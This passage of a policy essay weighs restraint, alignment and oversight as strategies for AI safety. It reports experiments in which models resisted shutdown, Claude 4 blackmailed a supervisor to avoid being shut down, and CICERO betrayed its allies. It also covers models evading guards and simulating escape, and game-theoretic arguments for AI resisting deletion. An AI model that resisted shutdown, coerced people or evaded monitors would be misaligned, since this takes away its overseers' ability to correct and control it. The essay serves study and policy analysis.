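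Such monitoring alarms people who fear a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison works well for chip factories and large data centres, but less well for Plan S, which would have officials interview scientists about their research. Such limits on research deserve stronger legal safeguards.

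Treaty drafting can also start before there is political will. Scher and colleagues describe a staged agreement that begins with transparency and measures to build trust. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) wants people to write rival plans in the same year-by-year detail, because a plan that sounds sensible in outline may contain contradictions. Drafters should also work out who would have the authority to act, and when. Fist and colleagues want governments to decide in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They worry that without such preparation, public anger will lead to crude measures such as a general ban on new data centres.

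In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. This would be quicker than a treaty, but any company could leave a voluntary framework when doing so was to its advantage.

People who design ways to slow AI development should also measure how much delay they would cause. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are median estimates from the AI Futures Project's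 model, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty around the waiting-period figures. They still suggest that rules should restrict the use of AI in AI research, and not just the start dates of training runs.

The remaining task is to persuade the public. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Amodei said there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph" that few people believed in. Two years later he signed the July letter, though he still rejects a pause. The wider public may be easier to convince. In October 2025 scientists, celebrities and religious leaders called for a ban on superintelligence until it is reliably safe, and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported a poll in which the public generally agreed. The Future of Life Institute ran the poll alongside the letter, so it is weaker evidence than an independent survey.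 Agreement in a poll is also far from enough to make governments act. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside greed and politics, and suggested that the promise of prosperity might win more support than fear.

### If America slows down, will China win?

The most common objection to restraint is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will keep going at the same speed and take the lead. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tested this by estimating how much Chinese progress depends on following American companies.

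Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, going by public release dates. A ChinaTalk article would add two months, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while. To estimate how far behind China would be on its own, the article uses calculations by the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies then recover around 6.5 months through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Without a leader to follow, they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

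This estimate assumes that computing power will keep producing capability at its past rate, and that Chinese companies won't make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. The 6.5-month figure rests on little evidence, some of it from distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk suggests that the true benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers also get cheaper training data, stolen secrets and news of which ideas worked.

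If the figures are roughly right, a modest American slowdown would shrink the lead over Chinese companies by less than the objection implies. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. Withholding finished models from the public might not shrink the lead, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy, but it also wouldn't slow research inside the American companies.

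The estimates give much less support to a long American halt. Even the larger figure is barely more than a year, and Scher and colleagues expect that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, which requires a deal with China. He would pause research now to show that America is serious, then negotiate for Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

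China has its own reasons to agree. Astral Codex Ten points out that an enforced tie is attractive to the country that is losing, and China's leaders also have to worry about disorder and loss of control. America's lead therefore gives it leverage in negotiations, but it will have less if Chinese companies catch up before talks begin.

### Could a halt last forever?

The opposite fear is that a halt would succeed and deprive people of cures for diseases, a great deal of wealth, and better AI's help against pandemics and nuclear war. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes this fear seriously even while promoting Plan A. He calls blocking technology historically one of the worst bets a society can make, because a little of it causes needless poverty and death, and a lot can trap a civilisation in pessimism permanently. A slowdown could also become permanent by accident if it ends only when experts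 agree that alignment is solved, since a few determined doubters might keep it going indefinitely.

Katja Grace, a researcher who has run large surveys of AI experts, answered part of this in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who love technology don't have to want every technology, and that rejecting one likely to destroy the world is no more backward than refusing radioactive toothpaste. Her reply is persuasive if the danger is high, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand will still see a permanent halt as a terrible waste.

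The loss also depends on what the halt covers. Under Plan S people would keep today's AI, and under Plan A they would get systems as good as the best human experts within a few years. Alexander expects this slow path to bring a cure for cancer by 2035. Those benefits would make Plan A far easier to accept than Plan S, provided the systems that produce them stay under control.

History gives little reason to expect any halt to last forever. Plan A cites nuclear treaties as a reason to doubt that a pause could last fifty years, and the same record should reassure people who fear an endless one. But it also counts heavily against a cultural plateau, which would have to last for thousands of years. For most supporters of restraint, the realistic goal is a slowdown of years or decades.

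## The alignment view: shape AI goals and give AI systems reasons to cooperate

If restraint only delays extremely powerful AI, people may still have to live alongside it. To make that safe through alignment, Cappelen and colleagues recommend technical research on the goals that AI systems acquire. They also recommend treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, so that even a system with unwelcome goals does better by working with people than by fighting them.

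### How much alignment survival needs

For humanity to survive, AI only needs to have no reason to destroy it, a condition Cappelen and colleagues call "AI indifference". An AI with no hostility toward people could still have such a reason. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might try to take the electricity that keeps people alive.

Funders who want AI to have good values have to support research on which values those are, whose they should be and how a machine could learn them. If they want only to ensure human survival, they can leave most of those questions open and fund work on limits, such as AI that uses modest resources, stops when people tell it to and finishes a job without trying to secure its own position. They would also judge models differently, because a chatbot that gives bad moral advice lacks good values but matters much less for survival than a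 polite one that hides its plans.

Pure indifference wouldn't last, though. If a company built a brilliant AI that left for space and ignored people, the company would lose its investment and go back to work on an AI that would stay and earn money. Cappelen and colleagues also expect companies to want AI workers that help them beat their rivals, which means training AI to favour some people over others. Research on harmless goals therefore has to succeed with ambitious systems that do useful work.

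Svarc replies that companies have an even stronger incentive to avoid AI that wants to destroy humanity. They surely have an incentive to avoid any fault a customer would notice. But they are less likely to notice a goal that becomes dangerous only when the system is powerful enough to act on it, so public and charitable money will probably do the most good if spent on that problem.

### What training teaches

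Developers shape a modern AI's goals through training instead of writing them into its code. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model towards the one they prefer. A model can do well in training while learning a goal its developers didn't intend. Svarc discusses a small example from a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, in which a model had to evaluate algebraic expressions by asking the user for any missing values. When nothing was missing, the model asked a question anyway, as if its goal were to ask at least one before answering. Svarc notes that Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show this kind of failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

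In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built a mathematical model of an agent in a situation that its training never covered. They assumed that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best possible behaviour in training. For any such goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown in the new situation, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to creates a goal that fits the training just as well. With this second goal, an agent that cares enough about later rewards will refuse to shut down. The chance that such an agent accepts shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls with every extra state that could be swapped in.

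In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it has never come across one, because it has learned something general about theft. This is a good objection to the mathematics, though it leaves open how well training generalises when the stakes are far higher. Thorstad approves of proposals to give models plenty of practice with shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training, which would be sensible to fund.

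Thorstad also reviews the experimental evidence. In a 2026 study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even when the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of runs.

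Much of this may have been confusion. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models that complying meant exactly this: to keep using the command. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by something more capable. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, this should have made them resist more.

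Confusion is less likely to explain what Anthropic's Claude 4 did in a 2025 test. The model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. These tests are weak evidence about extremely powerful AI, because none of them put many lives at stake and newer models have since replaced the ones involved. But they suggest better experiments, in which researchers could vary the clarity of the request, the reason for it and the harm at stake to find out which of these changes a model's behaviour.

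### The price of safer goals

Some methods of making AI accept shutdown also make it less useful, which is one form of safety tax. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents not to care how long they run. Such an agent can prefer one way of spending two hours to another, but it has no preference between running for two hours and running for five. In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested the idea in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, and to choose almost at random between a short game and a long one.

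Thorstad objects that the long game is often better. In his example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it because more time means more coins, while the neutral agent presses it about half the time. If the short game offers one coin and the long game a thousand, the neutral agent still chooses at random and averages about 500 coins.

Some of that loss is intended, because the designers fear an agent that always postpones its own shutdown to earn more. But an AI running a hospital's backup power during a storm should care whether it will still be working in the morning. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea because it compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time.

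Making a model safer can add expense and make it less useful. Whether this alignment tax is justified depends on how common and how dangerous shutdown resistance is, so better experiments could save money as well as lives. If a safe model is much less useful than an unsafe one, customers may buy the unsafe one, and the safety method will protect only the most careful users. Anyone who expects companies to keep racing should therefore prioritize methods with a low alignment tax.

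One method that takes little effort is to make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them. Another is to build AI that is unsure what people want and tries to find out. Such an AI would treat a shutdown request as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Similarly, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. But this approach works only if the AI already cares what people want.

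### How much conflict to expect

In his defence of alignment, Svarc compares AI systems to countries, which often have conflicting goals but rarely try to destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues rely partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Svarc replies that this doesn't establish how much power they would seek. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more isn't always better for him, and an AI might similarly have other goals that limit how much power it seeks.

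Cappelen and colleagues agree with much of this, but they answer that countries keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the other could do, and people may be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. They are also unsure that countries will avoid destroying humanity over thousands of years. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely, only that it had a significant chance of failing.

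That is enough to justify heavy spending on alignment, provided the spending changes the odds. Svarc's criticism matters more for choosing which research to fund. He asks for a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction, and complains that Cappelen and colleagues cite a list of alignment failures, half of which predate the training method they are criticising. A study that tested one plausible route to catastrophe would be more useful than many more examples of odd behaviour.

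In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues break the danger into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. They define bad treatment as constantly destroying and replacing AI systems, taking what their labour produces and frustrating most of their goals. If the three probabilities are 50, 40 and 20 per cent, the risk from this route is 4 per cent. Halving the chance of bad treatment would reduce it to 2 per cent, without any advance in machine learning.

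### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain how treating AI systems badly could lead to war with them. (Goldstein also co-wrote the survival stories.) They focus on AI systems with roughly human abilities, including some that are considerably weaker or stronger than people. People can switch off systems below that range, which in their view include today's, while vastly stronger systems might have nothing to fear or gain from people.

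The conflict arises because AI systems are property under present law, and their owners may change or delete them at will. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has a strong reason to replace it. The AI has an equally strong reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is gone. The police and the government would take the owner's side, so the AI would have to prepare to fight them too. A limited attack would be a mistake for either side, because the other would recover and hit back. The threat of legal punishment wouldn't deter the AI, which already expects people to shut it down.

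Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. An attack is any action meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one. This table combines their game under present law with the version in which AI systems can make enforceable contracts. Each pair lists the AI's payoff first, then the humans'.

| AI | Humans | Present law | Enforceable contracts |
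|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Attacks | Don't attack | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Doesn't attack | Attack | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Doesn't attack | Don't attack | 3,000 / 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, if the AI expects humans to attack, it gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it expects them not to attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumption that attacking is better than holding back while the other side attacks. Salib and Goldstein admit that other games are possible, including one in which each side would keep the peace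 if it trusted the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Giving AI a right not to be deleted might seem the obvious remedy. In the model, humans could then still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it less badly. The AI's payoff would be 1,500 from obeying, compared with 1,000 from fighting, and humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving the AI alone.

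That peace is fragile. Humans must give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI and keep more than 3,000 to make the arrangement worthwhile for themselves, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. No such right could work if a successful attack were worth only 3,999. The AI would also have to trust people to keep a promise that costs them money, and factory farming suggests that people make few sacrifices for the welfare of other species.

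### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. For example, an AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on prime numbers. At present, its owner could forbid the deal or take the proceeds. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would discourage people from destroying it or extorting money from it. Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show how insecure property discourages trade. The Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants, and foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal because a trading partner might be imprisoned before paying.

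Humans and AI couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a serious breach might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and the gains from these accumulate. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace. Trades also benefit humans, unlike a right not to be deleted, so a human promise to respect them is easier to believe.

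The calculation ignores that people usually value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that accounting for this would generally just require more trades, but if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Bigger trades would change the totals, but both sides would still need patience. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next year has little reason to care about decades of profitable trade.

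Contracts also don't remove the danger of mistrust. If either side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation of peace.

They cite encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had roughly similar abilities and couldn't rapidly copy themselves, as AI systems might.

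### Where the bargain could fail

Trade gives AI a reason to keep peace with people only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to offer even if AI became better than people at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Likewise, an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it can use its chips for the search. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy instead, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

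An AI might also keep its bargains only until it was strong enough to break them. CICERO, a Meta system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then betrayed them. Courts could penalize an AI for failing to deliver a vaccine, but not for a successful takeover. Goldstein and his co-authors made a similar point against Svarc, arguing that deterrence needs comparable power. Contracts are therefore most promising while humans and AI are fairly evenly matched. Anyone who expects AI to race far past human ability should put more of her money into shaping its goals.

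Rights could also speed up people's loss of power. An AI that can own property can save, invest and buy more computing power, and millions of such AIs might come to own most of the economy without breaking a law. For safety, Salib and Goldstein would refuse AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, though close monitoring conflicts with treating AI as a partner. These limits would be hard to maintain, because a rich AI could hire people to do the forbidden research or lobby to change the law. The AI might see a later attempt to take back its property as the start of an attack. If legislatures grant AI systems property rights, they should decide beforehand how much computing power an AI may own.

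### What companies and governments can do now

Companies have made small gestures towards treating AI well. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

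In Salib and Goldstein's terms, promising to keep a model's weights is close to giving it a right not to be deleted, and it has the same limitations. A stored model can't pursue any goals, and its owner can break the promise. Salib and Goldstein also describe how a company that may not delete a model could still give nearly all its computers to a successor. But the promise costs companies little, and it might slightly reduce a model's reason to resist being replaced. Paying models for their work would come closer to a real bargain, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that companies will give their outdated systems bank accounts unless the law requires it.

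If today's AI systems are still too weak to threaten humanity, there is no safety reason to grant them contract rights yet. But it makes sense to start drafting the law now, because law changes slowly and the period in which bargaining works may be short. Lawyers would have to decide, for example, whether a million copies of one model count as one owner or a million. They wouldn't have to settle whether AI is conscious, since the argument depends only on how AI behaves.

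Cappelen and colleagues also suggest investing in the space industry, so that humans and AI would have less reason to fight over resources. In some of the futures they imagine, AI takes the Earth and people move to Mars, or to a planet where machines break down. Space investment looks like a poor use of safety money for the next few decades. Early conflicts would probably be over chips and power stations on Earth, and AI systems would survive in space more easily than people would. A small colony would not be enough either, because a few thousand survivors whose numbers never recovered would still amount to near-extinction.

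## The oversight view: detect and disable dangerous AI systems

If the other layers fail, people can survive only by finding dangerous AI systems and disabling them in time. Cappelen and colleagues expect the tools for this to be expensive, even if perfect oversight is possible.

The case for investing in oversight holds even if most AI systems are safe. If twenty companies train powerful AI and nineteen align theirs, the twentieth company's system is still a threat, and the other companies' alignment research won't stop it. Perhaps nobody, including the company that failed, will know in advance which system is dangerous.

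### What to pay for

People who rely on oversight would fund interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations to work out what it is doing. A system that hides its plans can still give good answers, so behavioural tests may not expose it. Cappelen and colleagues mention one tool, an AI lie detector. Researchers look for patterns inside a model that track whether a statement is true, then search for answers that contradict those patterns. They can check such a tool by training a small model with a secret goal and seeing whether a team that doesn't know the goal can find it.

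Monitoring covers what AI systems do once people are using them. Even an accurate monitor creates a lot of work. Suppose AI systems take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which about ten are real. Staff have to investigate every alarm, and if they see a thousand false alarms for each real one, they will start dismissing alarms without investigating them. A monitoring budget therefore has to cover investigators and a slower, more careful second check.

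A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous test results as evidence that it is safe. Outside evaluators have less at stake if someone else pays them, but they need the company to let them examine unreleased models. Even then, they can't easily show through testing that a detector is reliable enough for oversight. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one dangerous plan in 10,000, they would have to see it catch about 30,000 test plans in a row, all of them similar to real ones.

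Incident reports can supply some of the missing evidence. If a shutdown took ten minutes when engineers expected ten seconds, every other company with the same equipment needs to know. Near misses should also be more common than disasters, so they give a better idea of how often a safeguard fails.

Alignment researchers try to train AI to accept shutdown, but oversight requires a shutdown method that works even if the AI resists. People also have to be willing to use it. If a city's hospitals and payment systems run on the suspect model, officials will hesitate to shut it down over an alarm that is probably false. Manual backups, practice shutdowns and a clear rule about who decides would make that decision easier, and none of these requires a scientific breakthrough.

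If tools detect 95 per cent of dangerous systems, people act in time on 95 per cent of those, and shutdown works in 95 per cent of those cases, oversight stops about 86 per cent of dangerous systems. Perfect detection would raise that only to about 90 per cent, so a funder who cares about oversight shouldn't spend everything on detection.

### How small risks accumulate

Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think oversight is unlikely to protect humanity for thousands of years. Every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a human operator, a regulator, a programmer or a physical switch. They call this *bottlenecking*, and it limits how reliable oversight can become.

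Oversight needs to be almost perfectly reliable. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare the problem to darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require this precision, so careless or hostile use can do more harm as AI grows more powerful, while safety work gets harder with each improvement.

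Small risks matter because humanity has to survive all of them. If oversight has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.37, so the chance of destruction is about 63 per cent. The same calculation gives these chances of destruction for other risks and periods:

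| Risk each year | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

The table assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that each year is independent, but neither has to be true. If the real uncertainty is whether a shutdown method works at all, a method that passes its first serious test may be safe for good, and later years would add little risk. Safety could also improve, perhaps with AI's help. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 1.5 per cent.

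Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress will be uneven, because new capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone has a safeguard for them, which they call *equilibrium fluctuation*. Suppose oversight is flawless except in one year out of fifty, when the risk of destruction is 2 per cent. Over a thousand years, the chance of destruction would be about a third. The 2024 paper compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman can be ahead nearly all the time and still fail to prevent a disaster during a brief period when he isn't.

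If that's right, most of the money should go to reducing risk in the bad years. Early tests for new capabilities and the authority to delay a release until a safeguard exists would improve the chance of survival more than making the quiet years slightly safer.

### Oversight as a temporary measure

Defenders of oversight can reply that it only has to work until something better replaces it, such as a lasting ban or AI with goals that people have good reason to trust, not for a thousand years. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk over thirty years is about 3 per cent. Even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which makes surviving a millennium almost impossible, people have about a three in four chance of getting through thirty years.

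*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses accumulating risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p*, and rounds are *τ* apart, the half-life is *τ* × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*). A 0.1 per cent risk once a year gives a half-life of about 693 years. If each new generation of AI brings a 10 per cent risk, the half-life is between six and seven generations, which is less than seven years if generations arrive every year and about twenty if they arrive every three years. People who want to use oversight as a bridge therefore have a reason to space out the risky steps as well as to make each one safer.

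Under Cappelen and colleagues' definitions, a ban or alignment would count as the reason for humanity's long-term survival in this case, but oversight would have kept people alive long enough for either to happen. So while their argument is a good reason not to depend on oversight forever, it is a much weaker reason not to fund it.

The reply fails if nobody builds the replacement. A company with a working monitor may feel less urgency about alignment, even though each year of monitoring adds to the risk. If oversight teams disable a system with dangerous goals, they can help by preserving it so that alignment researchers can study how it acquired those goals.

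### Who supervises the strongest AI

Oversight gets harder when an AI understands its work better than the people checking it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that weaker but trusted judges, human or AI, can supervise a more capable AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so the judge has to compare their arguments instead of solving the problem. Recursive reward modelling uses AI evaluators to help judge other AI systems, in a chain that leads back to human judgement. Researchers can also check every step of a model's reasoning, which works best in subjects like mathematics, where each step has a right answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI agents, considers it too early to rank these methods for agents doing real work.

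Some evidence supports debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges either heard a debate or questioned a single AI adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the evidence that mattered. Most people who use AI have only a single adviser. As a remedy, the paper proposes accepting an answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. Three independent checks that each miss one false claim in ten would together miss one in a thousand.

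Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to get past another model guarding against it. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. When two players are 400 points apart in a game's own ratings, the weaker one wins about one game in eleven. They used the results to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model whose general rating was 400 points above the guard's.

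The estimated success rate for oversight was 51.7 per cent in debate, where a judge guessing at random would get 50 per cent. It was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10 per cent in spotting sabotaged computer code, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates fell further against stronger systems.

Those estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps check an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90 per cent chance of success have only a 73 per cent chance overall. Nested oversight can still help. In the most favourable cases in their mathematical model, dividing a large capability gap into steps raised the chance of success from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. Extra steps didn't help when the task gave the evading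 model an advantage over an equally capable guard.

These figures are projections from simple games in which researchers told the models to deceive, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often real oversight would fail, but the differences between the games are useful. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little. In the code game, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. This suggests funding forms of supervision that favour the supervisor as both sides improve.

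Later work has not supplied a proven method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for AI agents that take many actions in sequence. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also finds no research on how people could keep up with the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. That looks like an unusually clear gap for a funder to fill.

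The need for capable AI supervisors conflicts with restraint in AI development. A ban on advanced AI would also forbid the advanced systems that might protect against dangerous ones, and a company could justify building a more powerful model by promising to use it as a supervisor. The supervisor would also have to be trustworthy. If a company can't tell whether its newest model is safe, it can't safely use a copy of that model to supervise it. It has to use an older model that it trusts, and that model falls further behind the newest one in capability with each release.

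Companies could delay releasing a model until the best trusted guard is close enough to it in capability. They could also train specialist guards, since a model might be good at inspecting code without being good at everything else. Supporters of restraint could back research on specialists much more easily than work on ever stronger general-purpose guards.

### Safeguards that invite more powerful AI

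Reliable safeguards may encourage developers to build more dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI won't stay safe, because researchers will keep making safe systems more powerful and may give up some control to do so. Suppose a company could make a perfectly controlled system 20 per cent more capable by accepting a one in a thousand chance of disaster. If it did this ten times, the system would be about six times as capable and the total risk would be about 1 per cent. No single step would look reckless, and a rival might take any step the company refused.

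Some argue that better safeguards make developers go faster. As evidence, they point out that many existing AI systems have almost no chance of causing serious harm, yet developers have gone on to build more powerful ones. This shows only that having a safe product doesn't make developers stop. A company under pressure from its rivals might build the next model whether or not it has good monitoring, in which case the monitoring is a clear gain.

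The danger is greater when a model could not be released without the safeguard, perhaps because a regulator would refuse permission. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this worry further, comparing safety measures to chalk that helps a doomed rock climber get higher before she falls. Regulators could reduce the danger by demanding a lower failure rate from more powerful models, since their failures would do more damage. A safeguard good enough for one model would then not automatically justify releasing the next.

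### When control gives AI a reason to resist

Strict control makes it harder to treat AI systems as partners. It could also strengthen the incentive to strike first in Salib and Goldstein's game, whether or not an AI has feelings. Any resulting conflict would make the systems harder to control.

In the alignment view's example, mistreatment of power-seeking AI carried a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, assuming a 40 per cent chance that people would treat it very badly. If strict control raised that chance to 60 per cent, the risk would rise to 6 per cent. The controls would then have to prevent a third of those catastrophes just to bring the risk back to 4 per cent.

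Oversight also raises a moral problem if AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own. In a 2025 article on whether AI safety and AI welfare are in tension, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that many safety measures, including constraint, deception and surveillance, would raise ethical questions if people used them on one another. They judge the tension moderately strong and want researchers to look first for measures that promote both safety and welfare.

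*AI Welfare Risks* (Moret, 2025) similarly argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could harm them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. The simplest solution would be never to build AI that deserves such consideration, but they suspect this is unrealistic and may not remain possible for long.

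The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* calls the choice between protecting people and protecting AI a false one. It acknowledges tensions between the two goals but suggests that many of the best measures would help both, and it warns that an AI with no way to cooperate may hide, escape or fight. In an interview quoted in the forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power would have no obvious reason to treat other AI systems kindly.

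These replies fit some oversight tools better than others. Interpretability might reveal signs of distress as well as hidden plans. Pausing and storing a suspect system gives it less reason to fight than deleting it would and, if the stored copy is secure, protects people almost as well. Routine deception in safety tests is harder to defend, because people who often lie to AI systems will struggle to make promises those systems believe. Kinder treatment may do nothing to restrain a system that wants to destroy humanity for reasons of its own. People would still need to be able to switch off such a system, so it makes sense to soften controls only where they keep that ability.

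### Many AI systems that restrain one another

In Dung's additional survival story, rival AI systems, perhaps all misaligned, keep one another from taking over, so people don't have to supervise anything. Similarly, he argues, no human has yet destroyed humanity because no individual has the power to do it and a large group that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a possible fifth story, but in their version aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. They connect it to scalable oversight, because each aligned system could help test the next. Their version still needs some alignment to succeed, whereas Dung's might not need any.

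They also use a simple model to explain why many systems might be safer than one. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of survival. If there are many, about 30 per cent of them will be aligned. If they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones would get roughly 30 per cent of the world's resources and could keep humanity alive. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer that share to a 30 per cent chance of getting everything.

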